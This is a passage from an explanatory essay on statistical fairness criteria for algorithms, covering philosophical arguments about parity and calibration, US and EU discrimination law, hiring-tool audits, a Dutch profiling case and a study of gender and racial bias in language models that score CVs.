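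They call this price uncontroversial, but it violates all three criteria. Independence fails because X₁ has a slight correlation (0.1) with D. Separation fails because the price is still associated with D among customers with equal claims. Sufficiency fails because customers who pay the same price differ in how variable their claims are, and that variability is determined by X₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with D. Requiring independence would also have odd effects on competition. This insurer would have to charge everyone the same price, while a rival whose customers happened to show no correlation between X₁ and D could keep using X₁.

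The failure of sufficiency is less serious than it sounds, because at any given price the average claim is the same for every value of D and only the spread differs. The word "uncontroversial" also depends on Lindholm and colleagues' assumption that law or social norms permit the use of X₁. If X₁ were the burglary rate in the customer's district and D were ethnicity, someone could accept every number in the example and still ask why one ethnic group lives where burglary is common.

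#### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues from a case that has no history or prejudice in it. Each person receives a coin marked with its probability of landing heads, and will toss it once. An algorithm reads the mark, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if it exceeds 50%. People then go into two rooms, which play the part of social groups. With 20 people in each room, the expected results might be:

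| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 75%, 8 marked 12.5% | 10 marked 60%, 10 marked 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 | 10 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm treats everyone according to their own coin, and it is hard to see whom it wrongs. Yet it violates demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision. *People are not coins* (2022) recounts that Hedden examines 11 criteria and concludes that ten of them are not necessary for fairness. The one he does not rule out is calibration, which requires that, in each room, about 75% of the people with a score of 75% get heads.

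The base rates in the two rooms are equal here, so an algorithm that predicted every toss correctly would satisfy parity. The problem arises because the tosses are unpredictable. This makes the case more damaging to critics who reject parity but keep equalized odds. If a criterion is unsound because one fair algorithm violates it, equalized odds is unsound too.

*People are not coins* replies that the case differs from ordinary predictions in a morally important way. The mark describes the individual's own coin, whereas most real systems judge a person by data about other people who resemble them. Criteria that are unnecessary for the first kind of prediction may still be necessary for the second. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) holds that arguments from single examples do not generalise, since a violation of calibration may be unfair in one context but not in another. Both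 replies leave room for criteria that apply in particular settings, but neither restores a criterion as a condition that every fair system must meet, because one counterexample refutes a universal claim.

Other authors dispute the special status of calibration. Its supporters often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for different groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that every actual person belongs to many groups. For example, 70% of the women who receive a score of 70% could be suitable, but 90% of those with a degree and only 50% of those without one. It is then unclear what the score means for any particular woman. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in ordinary hiring nobody thinks a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. If these objections succeed, premise 3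 may rule out every statistical criterion, which is a reason to use them all as evidence about fairness rather than as definitions of it.

#### Questions whose answers differ by group

Language models raise a newer version of the problem. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair model must sometimes treat groups differently. One of their examples is the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women. Asked whether the draft applies to a given person, an accurate model answers yes for men and no for women, a gap of 100 percentage points. Equal rates of "yes" would require false answers. The researchers built eight sets of questions, 16,000 in total, and tested ten models. Existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognising relevant differences.

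The draft question clearly supports premise 1. It also shows the limits of premise 2, because a law can be unfair even though a truthful answer about it is not. But a defender of parity can reasonably reply that the criterion was never meant for such questions, since nobody gains or loses a place when a model describes the law.

Wang and colleagues distinguish questions of fact from questions of value, such as whether a remark is more harmful when it is about one group than about another. The "correct" answer to a question of value is a moral judgement, so a perfect score means agreement with whoever wrote the answers.

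### What people without training think

The claim that a perfect classifier is obviously fair appeals to intuition, and several teams have studied ordinary people's intuitions about fairness. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed participants two algorithms' predictions for the same people, together with the true outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. One scenario involved predicting crime and the other predicting skin cancer. They chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers to find which criterion best matched that participant's choices. Demographic parity was the best match most often in both scenarios, even when they explained the alternatives and made them easier to evaluate.

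Other studies found more mixed results. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide money between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates, which fits premise 2 better than parity does, though the experiment compared individuals, not groups. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison and colleagues had 502 people compare pairs of models for bail decisions. These participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but in every trade-off tested, including those that involved equal outcomes, a sizeable minority strongly favoured the other side.

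Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people could apply demographic parity and two criteria based on error rates. Participants who understood a rule better tended to view it more negatively, so some support for these criteria may come from people who do not understand them.

None of these studies tests premise 2 directly. Someone who finds the less equal of two flawed algorithms more discriminatory may still think that an algorithm without errors would be fair. A direct test would show participants a classifier that is right about everyone and selects two groups at different rates, and vary the reason for the gap. If participants accepted the gap when it came from different disease rates but objected when it came from past discrimination, they would be rejecting premise 2 as a general rule while accepting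 it in medicine.

Even that result would not show whether the premise is true, because a majority can be wrong about fairness. But it could show that the premise is not common sense, and critics could then no longer treat it as obvious. Such surveys are also useful to a court or an employment agency that needs people to accept its decisions, whichever side has the better argument.

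## Selection rates in law and in audits

Courts have used selection rates as a warning sign for more than fifty years. Under American and European law, an employer must justify how it selects people if the gap between groups is large enough. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on the justification.

### Three steps in American employment law

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), black workers sued an electricity company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the jobs. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids such requirements even if the employer means no harm. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into the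 statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes how a case now proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

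The four-fifths rule applies at the first step. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how employers should check and justify their tests. The agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact.

The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are tiny. If the imperfect classifier in the hiring example selected four more women, it would pass with a ratio just above 0.8. But if men and women had equal chances of selection, a gap that wide among 600 men and 400 women would arise less than once in a thousand times. An employer who selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of only 0.6, but that gap could easily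 be due to chance.

The plaintiff also has to identify the practice that causes the gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were non-white and most other staff were white. The Court held that this comparison was not enough, because many employers could avoid such claims only by adopting racial quotas. A classifier that sorts applications is much easier to identify as a specific practice than the staffing of a whole company.

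### Where an accurate classifier can defend itself

An accurate classifier can fail the four-fifths rule and still be lawful, because the employer can defend its use at the second step. Under the Guidelines, the main defence is a validation study, which can show that a test predicts important elements of work behaviour, that its content is representative of the job, or that it measures a trait the job requires. A classifier's developers would normally try to show the first.

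If the label were "performed well in the first year" and the classifier predicted it without error for both old and new applicants, it would be hard to imagine better evidence of validity. But if the label is a recruiter's past decision, a perfect score shows only that the software copies recruiters. The employer would still have to show that the people recruiters liked did the job better. The Guidelines also tell employers to check their measures of job performance for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. The second step therefore depends, like the philosophical argument, on whether the label records the relevant fact.

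A company with a perfect classifier can easily win the third step if everyone accepts the label. With base rates of 60% and 40%, it cannot satisfy the four-fifths rule without making at least 32 errors, so no equally effective alternative exists. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the label and propose another, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they combined health with cost.

An imperfect classifier is easier to challenge in court than a perfect one. The one in the hiring example makes 200 errors and selects 56% of the men and 44% of the women. Another classifier, built from different features, might also make 200 errors but select 54% of the men and 47% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.87. If it cost no more to run, a plaintiff could ask why the company refused to use it.

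### Are separate thresholds lawful?

An employer generally cannot close the gap by setting separate thresholds for men and women, even though this method loses the fewest correct decisions. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores, or using different cut-off scores, on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Thresholds of 56% for men and 41% for women would violate this rule if the classifier's score counts as the result of such a test. An employer could argue that software which reads applications is not a test, but this would be risky, since the general ban on treating applicants differently because of sex would still apply.

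Discarding the results also carries legal risk. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and lacked one. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing the classifier with the narrower gap before anyone applies seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results.

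The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to alter the racial balance. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, which penalises an employer for refusing an alternative distinguished by its smaller racial impact.

### Disparate impact since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Federal agencies have since abandoned the doctrine. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed the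 doctrine from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money.

The Federal Trade Commission followed in August 2026 (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). The agency argued that disparate impact cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

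The most detailed legal argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which advises the EEOC that its Guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, and that the Guidelines make the defence so burdensome that employers prefer to balance their numbers by race. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent, with three restrictions:

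- Tests and background checks are "presumptively job-related", and an employer need only show that a practice is rational or helpful.
- The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself, and no external factor, caused the gap.
- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost.

The office is right that the first step alone would make many harmless practices unlawful, since groups rarely have equal base rates. But its first restriction fits poorly with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related. Congress adopted that wording partly to overturn the part of *Wards Cove* that had left the burden of persuasion with plaintiffs. The restriction would also leave biased labels largely unexamined, because an employer could defend a classifier that copies past recruiters without showing that those recruiters chose well.

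The second restriction could end a case against a perfect classifier before the employer had to explain anything. The whole gap in selection rates is already in the labels, so the employer could call it an external factor. By the same reasoning, Duke Power could have blamed the schools for its workers' lack of diplomas. The office avoids this result by pointing to signs that Duke Power intended to discriminate, although the courts had found no such intent.

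In a published reply, summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal agencies argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone. The office has more recent support from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a similar test in the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. That decision leaves Title VII unchanged, but it suggests that the office's argument might succeed in court.

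For now, disparate-impact liability remains law. Crowell & Moring points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, adds that workers can still sue and that Supreme Court precedent still binds the courts. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a disparate-impact claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over to proceed as a collective action in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applications.

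The four-fifths rule itself is closer to being withdrawn. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed the Guidelines from its own rules, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods. Ogletree Deakins stresses that rescission would leave employers' liability in place. It would, however, remove the accepted method of proving a defence, though courts might continue to use that method.

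Employers who try to correct disparities have also lost a defense against discrimination claims. Since 6 July 2026, they can no longer argue that they relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

Other proposals concern the data that label-free tests need. In July 2026, the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports cover employees, so they never showed applicants' selection rates. A separate plan, described by Ogletree Deakins, would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow an analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. That plan would matter more to an auditor,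 because nobody can calculate an impact ratio without such records.

### Indirect discrimination in European law

European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The rule is allowed if it has an objective justification, meaning that the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. Grazioso and colleagues note that, because of the word "would", nobody has to have suffered harm yet, so an auditor can examine a system before anyone uses it.

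In Europe, a statistical disparity can create a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut. European law has no general counterpart to the four-fifths threshold, so judges decide case by case whether a disadvantage is large enough. An employer would defend an accurate classifier at the justification stage. Its accuracy helps show that it is an appropriate means, provided the label matches the legitimate aim. The employer must also show that the classifier is necessary, which involves comparing it with less harmful alternatives. In an American case, the plaintiff has to prove that a better alternative exists.

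EU law allows preferences for a disadvantaged group within limits. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a rule favouring equally qualified women because it left room to consider each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate. Separate thresholds that place weaker female applicants ahead of stronger male ones would probably meet the same objection.

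#### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a standard statistic for such cases. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, among applicants with the same value of some legitimate factor R. For women in the hiring example, the difference is

DD(r) = P(A = woman | Ŷ = 0, R = r) − P(A = woman | Ŷ = 1, R = r).

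A positive value means that women make up more of the rejected applicants than of the selected ones. Overall, women are 46% of the applicants the imperfect classifier rejects (224 of 488) and 34% of those it selects (176 of 512). Women are 31% of both groups among applicants with a computer science degree and 73% of both among the rest. The unconditional disparity is therefore about 12 points, while the conditional disparity is zero at each level of R.

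Wachter and colleagues choose this form because it shows the makeup of both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, which they consider the best practice of the Court of Justice. They leave judges to decide which factors are legitimate and how large a disparity must be to be unlawful.

Amazon adopted the measure in its software for testing classifiers, but averaged it over the values of R, weighted by the number of people with each value. The average can hide disparities that cancel out. In the earlier case where half of each sex holds a programming certificate, the perfect classifier selects men at a higher rate among the holders (80% against 60%) and women at a higher rate among the rest (40% against 20%). The disparity is 24 points against women with the certificate and 24 points in favour of women without it, so the average is zero. An auditor should report the separate figures.

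#### Why the AI Act names no metric

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems, among others, as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to measure bias, leaving the choice to developers, future technical standards and the interpretation of discrimination law. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

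A compulsory metric would be hard to defend in a law that covers uses as different as recruitment and medical diagnosis, and it would fit poorly with European discrimination law. Grazioso and colleagues hold that statistical parity neither establishes discrimination nor rules it out, because a court still has to assess the particular disadvantage and its justification. But the Act's approach lets developers choose the measure on which their system looks best.

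### Bias audits in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not require true labels. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies with it, although a plaintiff might use that figure as evidence in a Title VII case.

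If a tool produces scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cutoff the company actually uses. In the earlier example, half of each sex scores above 80, so the median is 80 and the audit reports a ratio of 1. But if the company interviews only people who score above 90, it selects 30% of the men and 10% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

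Few employers appear to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the documents of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is ignoring the law or has no tool that the law covers.

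The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because employers with bad ratios have good reason to decide that the law does not cover their tools.

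### Student grants in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, a government agency used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for misuse of their grants. Students who lived away from their parents received more money, and investigators visited some of them to check where they lived. The profile used the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Only age is a protected characteristic, but together the three factors led the agency to check students with a migration background disproportionately often. The government apologised in 2024.

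Bargh and colleagues use the case to show why practitioners turn to criteria that ignore labels. The agency learned whether a student had broken the rules only if it investigated that student, so the other students have no label. Investigators therefore compared each group's share of the students selected with its share of all grant holders, which is demographic parity in another form. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires this comparison when it assesses profiling for indirect discrimination.

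An invented example shows how much the comparison leaves open. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 grant holders belong to a minority. The agency checks 200 of them and 300 of the other 8,000, and 30% of those checked in each group have broken the rules. The minority's selection rate is 10%, compared with 3.75% for the others. No label is needed to see that the burden of inspection falls unequally. Whether the profile also makes unequal errors depends on students whom nobody checked:

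| | Minority | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Grant holders | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Checked | 200 | 300 |
| Found to have broken the rules | 60 | 90 |
| Share of rule-breakers caught if 3% of each group break the rules | 60 of 60 = 100% | 90 of 240 = 37.5% |
| Share caught if 8% of the minority and 3% of the others do | 60 of 160 = 37.5% | 90 of 240 = 37.5% |

The agency's files would look the same in both cases. In the first, the agency catches every rule-breaker in the minority but misses most other rule-breakers. In the second, true positive rates are equal, but innocent members of the minority are still more likely to be inspected. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates are equal before relying on demographic parity. To check this, the agency would have to inspect a random sample of students.

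Even the group variable can be hard to obtain in Europe. Grazioso and colleagues note that data protection law puts ethnic origin, but not sex or age, among the special categories of personal data. An auditor may therefore know every decision and still be unable to compare ethnic groups.

### A language model that scores applicants

Researchers can avoid unequal base rates by writing the applications themselves. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent sex and race at random, so the groups had the same experience, education and skills on average.

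The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimate that, at a certain threshold, these differences would change the hiring chances of otherwise similar candidates by about one to three percentage points. Companies have since released newer models, so the figures may not hold for the tools employers use today.

Random assignment of names makes equal selection rates a much stronger test. Suitability cannot depend on a name that the researchers picked at random, so the true base rates are equal and a perfect classifier would pass. The audit can therefore show, without any labels, that apparent sex or race changed the score. The four-fifths rule would usually miss a gap of three percentage points, because a gap that size brings the ratio of selection rates below 0.8 only if the most selected group's rate is under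 15%.

The design also limits what the result covers. Real men and women do not submit identical CVs, so a model that ignores names could still reject more women because it penalises career breaks. It could also be useless at finding good employees. To learn whether people with high scores do the job better, an employer would have to hire some applicants with low scores too, and record how both groups perform.
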